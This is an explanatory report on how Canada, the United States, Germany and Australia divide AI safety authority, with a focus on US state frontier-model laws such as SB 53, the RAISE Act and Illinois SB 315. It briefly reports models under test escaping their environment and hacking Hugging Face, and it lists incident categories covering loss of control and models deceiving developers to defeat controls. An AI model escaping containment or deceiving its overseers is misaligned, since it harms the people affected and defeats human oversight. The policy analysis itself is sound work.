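# Dividing AI safety authority between national and subnational governments in Canada, the United States, Germany and Australia

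## How federations divide the power to regulate

A federation is a country whose constitution divides the power to govern between a national government and the governments of its parts. Those parts are states in the United States and Australia, provinces in Canada and Länder (singular Land) in Germany. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), neither level can typically change the division on its own, and each governs citizens directly. In a unitary state such as France, the national legislature can usually take back authority it has given to the regions. In a confederation, the center has only the authority that the members delegate to it, and its decisions bind the member governments rather than their citizens.

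Every federation has to settle "who can decide what when" (Da Silva, 2023, *Federalism as an institutional doctrine*). None of the four constitutions mentions artificial intelligence (AI), so governments have to fit it under older subjects such as commerce, crime or property. In the United States, who should regulate AI is in open dispute. President Donald Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). That same month, the Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, urged Congress to set a strong national minimum and let states go further.

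### Four separate powers

Regulating AI involves four powers, which different governments can hold. The power to make rules lets a government decide what companies and users must do, such as publish a safety plan or report an accident. The power to enforce covers inspections, investigations, fines and lawsuits. The power to fund covers paying for inspectors and their equipment, and a government that pays can attach conditions to the money. The power to override lets one government deprive another's rule of legal effect.

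A federation can set rules nationally and let its states enforce them, as the United States does with food labeling. When many states began considering their own labeling bills in the late 1980s, manufacturers lobbied Congress for a single standard. Congress then wrote national rules that the states may enforce but may not change, as Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) recount in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* US environmental law works similarly. Dwyer, in *The Role of State Law in an Era of Federal Preemption*, observes that Congress could displace most state environmental policy but rarely does so explicitly, because it needs the states' technical staff and their ability to adapt policy to local conditions. Under such an arrangement, enforcement of the same rules can vary widely, with frequent inspections in one state and almost none in the next.

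A government can use money to influence subjects on which it cannot easily legislate. *Federalism* (Bulmer, 2017) notes that the US Constitution makes no provision for national policy on health care or public education, yet the national government influences both, partly through conditional grants. Under Article 91a of Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law*, the national government pays half of what each state (Land) spends on improving its regional economy, although the state remains responsible for the task.

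National law usually overrides subnational law, but there are exceptions. Under Canada's *Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982*, the national parliament may legislate on old age pensions, but its laws may not affect the operation of provincial ones. In Germany, the more recent law prevails on nature protection, water management and a few other subjects, even if a Land enacted it. A government can also try to override another's laws without making a rule of its own. In July 2025, as Fu and Phillips-Robins describe, the US Senate defeated a proposal that would have barred enforcement of most state AI laws without replacing them with a national rule.

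### Exclusive powers, shared powers and national law carried out by states

Under exclusive powers, each subject belongs to one level of government, and a law from the wrong level is invalid even if the right level has never legislated. Canada is the clearest example. Its constitution reserves criminal law, patents and the regulation of trade and commerce to the national parliament, and reserves hospitals and "Property and Civil Rights" (roughly, private law such as contract and liability) to the provinces. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Division of Powers* (2019) calls this principle a doctrine of exclusivity. It is hard to apply because a law can touch several subjects at once. For example, a rule on AI that reads hospital scans concerns both health care and the trade in software.

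Shared powers, which lawyers call concurrent, let both levels make rules on the same subject, and the constitution supplies a rule for conflicts. Under section 109 of the Commonwealth of Australia Constitution Act, a state law that is inconsistent with a national law gives way, but only "to the extent of the inconsistency". National and state systems can therefore overlap for a long time, as they did in Australian workplace law until 2009, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *What is a concurrent power and what is an example of one?* Germany leaves its states less room. A Land may legislate on most shared subjects only so long as, and to the extent that, the national parliament has not. Bulmer concludes that in both countries, where national law is supreme, the states can regulate only the part of a shared subject that the national legislature chooses to leave them.

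In most federations, each level enforces the laws it has made, but a federation can also have its states carry out national law. Germany is the main example. Under Article 83 of the Basic Law, the Länder execute federal laws in their own right unless the constitution provides otherwise. Bulmer argues that the German method, if governments handle it well, can keep the law uniform while leaving each Land some discretion over what to enforce first.

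The United States mixes these patterns, with one list of national powers, a large area of overlap and many national programs that state agencies run. Its constitution, like Australia's and Germany's, leaves to the states any subject it does not give to the national level, while Canada's leaves the remainder to the national parliament. Canada's founders intended it to be the more centralized country, but Bulmer points out that the United States centralized over time while Canada's provinces grew stronger. This was partly due to court decisions and partly due to history, including the American civil war over secession and the concentration of Canada's large French-speaking minority in one province. The written list of powers alone is therefore a poor guide to which level of government will regulate something new.

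### Floors and ceilings

When national and subnational governments regulate the same point, the result depends largely on whether the national rule is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose a national law requires AI companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, and one state requires a report within 72 hours. If the national law is a floor, both rules apply, and a company operating in that state has to meet the shorter deadline. Companies in a neighboring state that allowed 30 days would still have to report within 15 under the national law. If the national law is a ceiling, the 72-hour rule has no effect and the deadline is 15 days everywhere.

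A company that reports within 72 hours breaks neither law, so the two rules do not strictly contradict each other. Whether the state rule survives depends on what the national legislature intended. The legislature can state its intent in the statute; otherwise a court has to infer it. *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), reports that the US Supreme Court has held that federal law can override state law that conflicts with Congress's goal of setting a ceiling. A national law might cap reporting deadlines alone, every duty connected with incidents, or all state regulation of AI. A state that loses its 72-hour rule under the narrowest version could still require audits.

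The US Clean Water Act sets a floor. ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that works on health law, explains that the act displaces state pollution standards weaker than the national one and permits stronger ones, which states have adopted. Ceilings have been far less common in US regulation, Buzbee (2009) writes. *Asymmetrical Regulation* (Buzbee 2007) argues that floors and ceilings differ in kind. A floor keeps other lawmakers and courts working on the problem, while a ceiling is a "unitary federal choice" made by one institution at one time. Manufacturers value the certainty of a ceiling. Buzbee worries that legislatures and agencies act on poor or old information, fall under the influence of the industries they regulate and are slow to correct themselves, so a ceiling can lock in a mistake. The argument has force for a technology that changes within months, but a floor lets states correct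 only a national rule that is too weak, not one that is too strict.

### Kinds of AI safety rule

AI safety rules come in seven kinds. Most of the examples below come from Fu and Phillips-Robins's survey of US state laws and bills as of September 2025.

| Kind of rule | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies disclose how they build models and manage risks | Bills in three states covering developers of the most advanced models |
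| Testing | Developers measure how a system performs or what harm it could do | A California bill on systems that make important decisions about people |
| Incident reporting | Companies tell an authority about serious failures | The invented 15-day and 72-hour duties above |
| Audits | An outside party checks a company's systems or conduct | The same California bill, for companies that use such systems |
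| Release conditions | A model must meet a standard before its developer releases it | A New York bill barring releases that pose "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents |
| Liability | A company answers in law for harm or for lack of care | Colorado's AI Act, as first passed, for developers who failed to take reasonable care against discrimination |
| Limits on particular uses | The law forbids or restricts an application | Bans in 22 states on generating child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images |

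Many laws about AI are not in the table. In 2024, sixteen US states set up bodies to study AI's use and effects, and fifteen created programs to fund research into its uses. These laws place no safety duty on anyone who builds or uses a model, and they cause few conflicts between levels of government.

### Oates's decentralization theorem

When economists ask which level of government should make such rules, as distinct from which level may, they usually begin with the decentralization theorem, which the American economist Wallace Oates set out in 1972. The theorem compares local governments that each choose how much of a public service to provide with a central government that provides the same amount to everyone. If a service has no effects outside the area that provides it, and central provision is no cheaper, local choice is at least as good, and better wherever tastes differ. Spillovers,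 the costs or benefits of one government's decision for people outside its territory, weaken that conclusion and can reverse it. Oates had in mind services such as parks and schools, but a safety rule is similar in that everyone in the territory lives under the same one.

Suppose two states of equal size, A and B, are deciding how many outside safety tests an AI system for hospitals must pass each year. Weighing safety against price and delay, the residents of A want two tests and the residents of B want six. Suppose also that the cost to a state, in millions of dollars, is the square of the difference between the number of tests required and the number its residents want, so a difference of one test costs $1 million, two cost $4 million and three cost $9 million. If each state sets its own number, there is no mismatch cost. The least costly national rule would require four tests, which would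 cost each state $4 million, or $8 million in total, so local choice is better in this example.

Suppose that hospitals in both states buy the same system, and that when a test in one state reveals a flaw, the developer repairs it in the other state too. Each test is then worth an extra $6 million to the residents of the neighboring state. The two state governments still choose two and six tests, because neither answers to voters across the border, and those eight tests give the neighbors $48 million in benefits. A national government that counted everyone's gains would require seven tests in each state. The mismatch would cost $26 million, but the fourteen tests would produce $84 million in spillover benefits. The net gain would be $58 million, which is $10 million more than under local choice.

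| Spillover per test | Who decides | Tests in A and B | Mismatch cost ($m) | Spillover ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each state | 2 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | Nation, one rule | 4 and 4 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| $6m benefit | Each state | 2 and 6 | 0 | +48 | +48 |
| $6m benefit | Nation, one rule | 7 and 7 | −26 | +84 | +58 |
| $6m benefit | Nation, a rule for each state | 5 and 9 | −18 | +84 | +66 |
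| $6m cost | Each state | 2 and 6 | 0 | −48 | −48 |
| $6m cost | Nation, one rule | 1 and 1 | −26 | −12 | −38 |

With a spillover of *k* million dollars per test, the best single rule is 4 + *k*/2 tests, and it beats local choice once *k* exceeds 4. In this model, that threshold always equals the gap between the two states' preferred numbers of tests, so the further apart their preferences are, the larger the spillover needed to justify a single rule.

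The last two rows matter for the argument over AI. If each test that one state demands costs the other $6 million in higher prices or delayed products, the single national rule is again better by $10 million, but it requires one test instead of seven. People who fear that one state's weak rule exposes the whole country can therefore cite Oates in favor of a strict national rule, and people who fear that one state's strict rule burdens the whole country can cite him in favor of a lenient one.

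One weak point of the theorem is its assumption that a central government must treat every place alike. In the table, a national government that set five tests for A and nine for B would do better than either alternative. If national law can vary by region, the case for local choice must rest instead on local officials knowing their own conditions better, or on a majority in the national legislature writing rules to suit its own districts. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, adds that larger spillovers do not always favor the center. Where local governments would provide more than the central one, residents gain more from their neighbors' efforts under local choice. Oates (2002) himself, in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, wrote that the real issue cannot be simply centralization against decentralization. The example also leaves out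 how states compete for business and learn from one another's rules.

Compliance costs can make a single rulebook the better choice even when local rules don't affect the neighbors' safety. If two rulebooks cost developers $8 million more than one, the advantage of local choice in the first two rows disappears. Fu and Phillips-Robins think this applies to developing large AI models, which are fairly similar products with high initial costs, low costs for each additional customer and buyers across the country. They see less need for uniformity in many uses of AI, such as judging mortgage applications, where states have long experience and local conditions differ. In their view, the case for state authority weakens gradually as a market becomes more national, with no single point at which it disappears.

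## Where development ends and deployment begins

If the case for a single rulebook gets stronger as a market becomes more national, a federation could let its national government regulate the development of AI models and its states regulate their deployment. Fu and Phillips-Robins call this division "one natural place to start" for the United States. Development here means everything a company does to create a model before others can use it: gathering data and training, testing and securing the model. Deployment means providing or using the model or a product built on it. The division works only if legislatures and courts can tell whether a law regulates development or deployment, and many laws touch both.

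### One model from data to use

Tern is an invented general-purpose model whose developer is headquartered in San Francisco. The table shows Tern at eight stages. The model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run or change it.

| Stage | Who acts, and where | What a government could attach a rule to |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The developer copies text from the web and pays contractors in several countries to grade answers | The copying, the contractors, the people whose data the developer takes |
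| Training | The developer runs thousands of chips in Texas for three months | The computers, the company's seat |
| Internal use | Engineers in San Francisco use Tern to write code for its successor | The company's seat, the staff |
| Release | The developer offers Tern online to customers in every state and licenses the weights to some of them | The sale, the customers |
| Hosting | A cloud company runs Tern on servers in Virginia | The servers, the cloud company |
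| Fine-tuning by others | A firm in Illinois trains Tern further on past hiring decisions | The firm's seat, the altered model |
| Building into a product | A payroll company in Ohio adds the altered model to its recruiting software | The sale of the software |
| Use on a person | An employer in Colorado ranks job applicants with it | The employer, the decision, the applicant's home |

No state can control all eight stages. Texas can regulate the data center, but the developer can do its next training run elsewhere or split it among several states. California can regulate the company wherever the chips are, and its authority is unusually broad because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Colorado, which has neither the chips nor the company, can influence Tern's training only by setting conditions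 on the sale or use of Tern within its borders. A national government with no large developer on its territory is in much the same position as Colorado, whatever powers its constitution gives it.

Internal use is hard to classify as development or deployment. Outsiders cannot yet use Tern, so it is still in development, but the engineers are already using it for real work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. The same work can therefore be both the use of one model and the development of another.

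Harm can also begin before a model is released. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A law that applies only after a release or sale would not have covered this. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, partly covers this stage, since its text, as published by Counsel Stack, refers to developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the state said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

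In November, California officials recommended going further. Their proposals include independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

When the Illinois firm fine-tunes, it is developing a model, in the sense that it creates something its customers cannot yet use, but it does so after Tern's deployment. The fine-tuning may weaken the original developer's safeguards. A rule that binds only the original developer does not cover this change, while one that binds only the Illinois firm holds it responsible for data and training that it had no part in and may be unable to inspect.

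### Three tests for classifying a law

Three tests help decide whether a law regulates development or deployment: which act triggers it, whom it binds and when it applies. Some laws fall into the same category on all three. A duty to guard unreleased model weights against theft regulates development, since training triggers it, it binds the developer and it applies before release. A ban on generating sexual images of children regulates deployment, since use triggers it, it binds the user and it applies at the time of use. The laws in the next table are harder to classify.

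| Law or proposal | Triggering act | Whom it binds | When the duty falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bill against releases that pose "unreasonable" risks | Release (deployment) | Developer (development) | Before release (development) |
| Liability of a developer for harm in use | Injury to someone (deployment) | Developer (development) | After the injury (deployment) |
| Colorado's AI Act, as first passed | Use in major decisions about people (deployment) | Developers and the businesses that use their systems (both) | Partly before first use (both) |
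| California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement | Internal use to build a successor (both) | Developer (development) | Before release (development) |

Colorado's law shows how a state can move a duty to an earlier stage. US courts typically impose liability for discrimination only after it has happened, usually on the employer or landlord. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that the Colorado act put requirements on developers before anyone had used their systems.

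The New York bill would influence training data and methods without mentioning them, because much of what makes a model dangerous or safe depends on choices made before release, such as which data to leave out, which behavior to reward and how long to test. Tern's developer would have to train it to New York's standard or keep it out of New York. Because a second training run is expensive, customers in Texas would probably get the version trained for New York.

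The effect of liability depends on how many states impose it. Suppose that Tern has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 billion in harm, spread evenly over its users, and that $10 million of extra training and testing would cut the chance to 0.2 percent. If every state makes the developer pay for harm to its residents, the extra work reduces expected damages from $20 million to $4 million, a saving of $16 million, so the developer does it. If only one state imposes liability, and a tenth of the users live there, the saving is $1.6 million and the developer does better to accept the risk. States with more than 62.5 percent of the users would have to impose liability before it changed Tern's training. A ban on release could change it with a single state, because the developer would lose all its profit there, provided that profit was more than $10 million. The example leaves out damage to the developer's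 reputation and the option of switching off risky features in one state.

A statute that reserved development for the national government would therefore have to specify which test applies. Under the trigger test alone, New York could keep its ban on unsafe releases and in practice set a training standard for the country. A test based on whom the law binds would block even ordinary state-law suits by injured residents against a developer. A test based on timing would allow those suits but prevent states from requiring testing before release.

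None of the three would cover indirect pressure on developers. A state could require its hospitals to buy only AI systems that an outside auditor has checked. Such a law would regulate hospitals' purchases, but any developer that wanted to sell to them would have to arrange an audit. Legislators can avoid part of the problem by listing the specific duties that states may not impose, instead of relying on the word "development."

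### The case for national development rules

The argument for national authority over development starts with economies of scale, because a developer sells the same costly model in every state. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that a developer can build many products on one model, so one state's rule about the model can affect buyers of all those products.

This argument is stronger for some duties than for others. If one state required a developer to remove certain data and another required it to keep them, no single model could satisfy both. If two states required slightly different safety reports, the extra paperwork would cost little compared with training. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that conflict between state laws on model development was plausible but had not yet occurred. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier models. All three concern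 transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Companies can most easily meet duties of this kind in several states at once. California's officials now propose a state power to cap recursive self-improvement, which would come much closer to letting one state decide for everyone.

The second argument for national authority is expertise. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and fifty states would compete for them. Fu and Phillips-Robins compare AI with medicines and nuclear power. The Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Most state agencies could not match that staffing. National security is another reason, since a model might help people make chemical or biological weapons and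 the national government already employs specialists in those dangers. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models for such risks.

Much of this expertise does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Under the framework, CAISI would develop these methods later, together with the companies it evaluates. A single regulator can also become a bottleneck. Critics of the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission argue that both agencies slow innovation well beyond what safety requires. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn supporters of preemption that federal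 control may not be lighter.

Someone who accepts the whole argument can still want state rules in the meantime. Congress could displace state laws quickly, but a working federal regime would take years to build, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns of a gap in which neither is in force. California's executive order cites "inaction by Congress" to justify the state's laws. Transparency rules suit this interim period because they produce information that a later national law could use. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the research organization GovAI, describes SB 53 as a response to two risks. Legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. The law therefore makes companies disclose how they manage risk and lets public bodies check what they say. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025),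 which the state commissioned from outside experts. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who favor an eventual federal role, also think state experiments with transparency may be valuable in the near term.

The break-in at Hugging Face weakens this reply somewhat. A reporting law provides useful evidence only if it covers the incidents that matter, and SB 53's threshold excluded one of the most serious so far. But that is a flaw in how California drafted the threshold, and a national law could have had the same flaw.

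### Computing power as a boundary

Even if development became a national matter, few people would want a federal agency to supervise every student who trains a small model, so legislators need a way to pick out frontier models. Many have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. SB 53 and several other US laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and it doesn't depend on where the chips are. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter. Developers would have to notify the regulator if a model exceeded the threshold, and the safeguards required would then depend on closer evaluation of the model.

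As chips improve and spending grows, more models cross a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators will have to either deal with many models or raise the threshold over time.

At the same time, developers learn to get more out of each operation, so capable models can stay below the threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, which is below even the EU's threshold. Raising the threshold to keep the number of models manageable would make this second problem worse.

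Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. A compute threshold meant to cover the most capable models can therefore miss some of them.

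Whether a law covers a model depends on what the law counts. Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Models now gain much of their ability in later phases, through methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and distillation, which trains a model on the output of another, usually larger, model.

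Suppose that Tern's pretraining took 8 × 10^25 operations and its reinforcement learning another 3 × 10^25. Tern exceeds the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26, only if a law counts both. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, counts the computing used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models that a developer distills from a frontier model, even if the distillation takes little computing.

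The broad way of counting would not by itself put Anthropic's smaller models over the threshold. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification on X that Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Outsiders can only guess which Claude models used more than 10^26 operations. A law also has to settle how to treat fine-tuning by someone other than the original developer. The Illinois firm might add only 10^22 operations to Tern. If the law adds Tern's original total to the firm's, a small company takes on the duties of a frontier developer, but otherwise nobody may be responsible for the altered model.

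Developers have proposed other criteria. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that this figure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports his example of three versions of Claude Sonnet that had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which may carry its own safety risks. Anthropic would prefer to measure what a finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI development work is already done by AI.

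A model's abilities are closer to what legislators care about, but they cannot be tested before the model is trained. A duty to notify a regulator before training therefore has to rest on something the developer knows in advance, such as planned computing power or spending. Duties that begin with internal use or release can depend on test results if regulators and developers agree on the tests.

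## What US states may do while Congress has not acted

Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Three states have (California, New York and Illinois), but none of their laws stops a company from training or releasing such a model. Whether a state could do so depends mainly on how courts protect interstate trade. Even the reporting duties that the states have chosen could face free speech objections under the First Amendment.

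### The police power and companies in other states

A US state legislature can legislate on any subject unless the national constitution, a national law or the state's own constitution forbids it, so it does not need to find a head of power first. Lawyers call this general authority over health, safety and welfare the police power. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold a fine for refusing a smallpox vaccination.

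This power extends to a company in another state if it does enough business with residents. The state's courts must have jurisdiction over the company, and the state must have enough connection with the matter to apply its own law. *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) was about jurisdiction. A woman had died in a crash in Montana, in a car that Ford had designed in Michigan, built in Kentucky and first sold in Washington State. The Supreme Court allowed the suit in Montana because Ford had long advertised, sold and serviced the same model there. By the same reasoning, a developer that sells subscriptions to Tern in Illinois can probably be sued in Illinois for harm that Tern causes there.

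The frontier laws differ in the connection to the state they require. New York's covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's SB 53, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, without mentioning California. Read literally, the law would bind a company in Paris with no customers in California, though a court would probably refuse to apply it that far. This matters little in practice so long as the leading developers have offices or customers in California.

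### Three laws on frontier developers

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which have models above the law's compute threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evades control.

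The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of internal use. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the law sets no particular standards on any of them. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks. But SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once the company publishes it. The company can still change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

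Under this method, the wording of company documents matters. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The two disagreed about which safeguards OpenAI's own framework required. Developers have less to fear from such claims if their commitments are vague, which is a weakness in a law meant to produce information.

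Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
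- deception by a model to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

An attack that steals data without hurting anyone can fall outside the first three categories, however alarming it is. This helps explain why the state did not treat the break-in at Hugging Face as reportable.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025). The penalties depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The act overrides new city and county ordinances on catastrophic risk, but it does not apply where federal law preempts it. If a federal reporting standard is at least as strict as the act's, the Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow that standard instead.

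New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which contained the ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable" risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendment she signed in March 2026 repealed and replaced the original text. The new version, as published by the New York State Senate, mainly imposes transparency and reporting duties and omits the ban on releases.

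New York's remaining requirements resemble those of SB 53, but the regulator is more active. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, so the requirements may grow without another vote of the legislature. According to BillTrack50 (2026), large developers must file disclosure statements and pay assessments to cover the office's costs, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, and the new office opened registration.

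Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, borrows most of its duties from the other two and adds a yearly independent audit of whether a developer has complied with the act. Because developers write their own frameworks, a developer with a weak one could still pass the audit. The audit does give an outsider access to evidence that a company would not otherwise publish. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the act sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing their results. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

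| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Whom it binds | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same two tiers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones |
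| Main duties | Framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal-use risk, whistleblower protection | Framework, report on each new model, registration, payments toward the regulator's costs | Framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal-use risk, whistleblower protection, annual audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
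| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Separate maximum for repeat violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |

Lawyers who advise developers disagree about how consistent the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as substantially harmonized and, in effect, a national standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. For now the first description fits better, since a company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or sooner where life is in danger, and submits to an Illinois audit has done most of what all three states require. New York could change that by using its power to write further rules.

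### Colorado's law on decisions about people

Colorado regulates a different stage of Tern's life cycle. Its 2024 AI Act concerned "consequential decisions," which affect a person's access to things like a job, a loan, housing or health care. The act had no compute threshold, so it could cover a simple program that scores tenants, but it would not cover a frontier model that only writes marketing copy. Besides its duty of care against discrimination, the original act required businesses using AI for such decisions to assess the systems' impact.

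That version never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which starts on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. A business that uses an automated system in a consequential decision must tell the person affected, explain an unfavorable result, and let the person correct wrong data and have a human review the decision. Developers mainly have to give their customers documentation about the system.

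The Colorado employer that ranks applicants with Tern would therefore have duties under this law, while Tern's original developer would have few or none. The developer would have to comply with SB 53 even if no employer used the model. Colorado's replacement law comes closer to regulating only deployment, where state laws are least vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

### The dormant commerce clause

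The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred from this that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has not acted, a limit known as the dormant commerce clause. Congress can lift this limit by authorizing the affected state laws. Unless it does, a company can challenge a state law by arguing that the law discriminates against outsiders, regulates conduct in other states, or burdens trade too heavily for the good it does.

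Discrimination is the most serious of the three. In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the Court struck down New Jersey's ban on waste from other states. A discriminatory law survives only if the state has no other way to achieve a legitimate purpose. Maine's ban on imported baitfish met that test in 1986 because the state showed that it had no reliable way to screen the fish for parasites.

SB 53 treats local and outside developers alike, and many of the companies it burdens are Californian. New York and Illinois are in a slightly weaker position, because most large developers have their headquarters elsewhere, so nearly all the burden falls on companies from other states. But in *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld a law that barred oil refiners from running gas stations, even though Maryland had no refineries and every company affected came from another state.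 The Court held that this alone was not discrimination. By the same reasoning, a ban on releasing dangerous models would not be discriminatory unless the legislature exempted models trained within the state.

Until 2023, opponents of state technology laws put more hope in the second argument. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court wrote that a state may not control commerce wholly outside its borders, and challengers read this as a near-automatic ban on laws with large effects elsewhere. The Court rejected that reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, but the state produces almost none of it, so farmers elsewhere had to pay for new pens.

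All nine justices agreed that such effects are not enough to invalidate a law. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in the main opinion that the older cases concerned discriminatory laws, which tied a state's prices to prices in other states to benefit its own consumers or businesses. He added that many ordinary state laws change how people behave elsewhere, and that a rule against them all would leave states with little power to regulate.

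Ross left in place a narrower rule that a state may not directly regulate transactions in other states between people who have no connection with it. Gorsuch contrasted the law in Ross with an Illinois law that did this, from *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). Illinois could have used that law to block a corporate takeover even if none of the shareholders lived there. Other parts of the Constitution also confine each state's authority to its own territory.

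SB 53 comes near this limit only for a developer with no offices or customers in California. Illinois's requirement for summaries of internal-use risk, which Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes, is harder to justify. The pork law set a condition on sales in California, whereas the Illinois requirement can apply to a model that engineers in San Francisco use and that nobody in Illinois can buy. Illinois can reply that the developer sells other models in the state and that a catastrophe in San Francisco could reach Chicago over the internet. California does not need this argument for a company whose engineers work in California.

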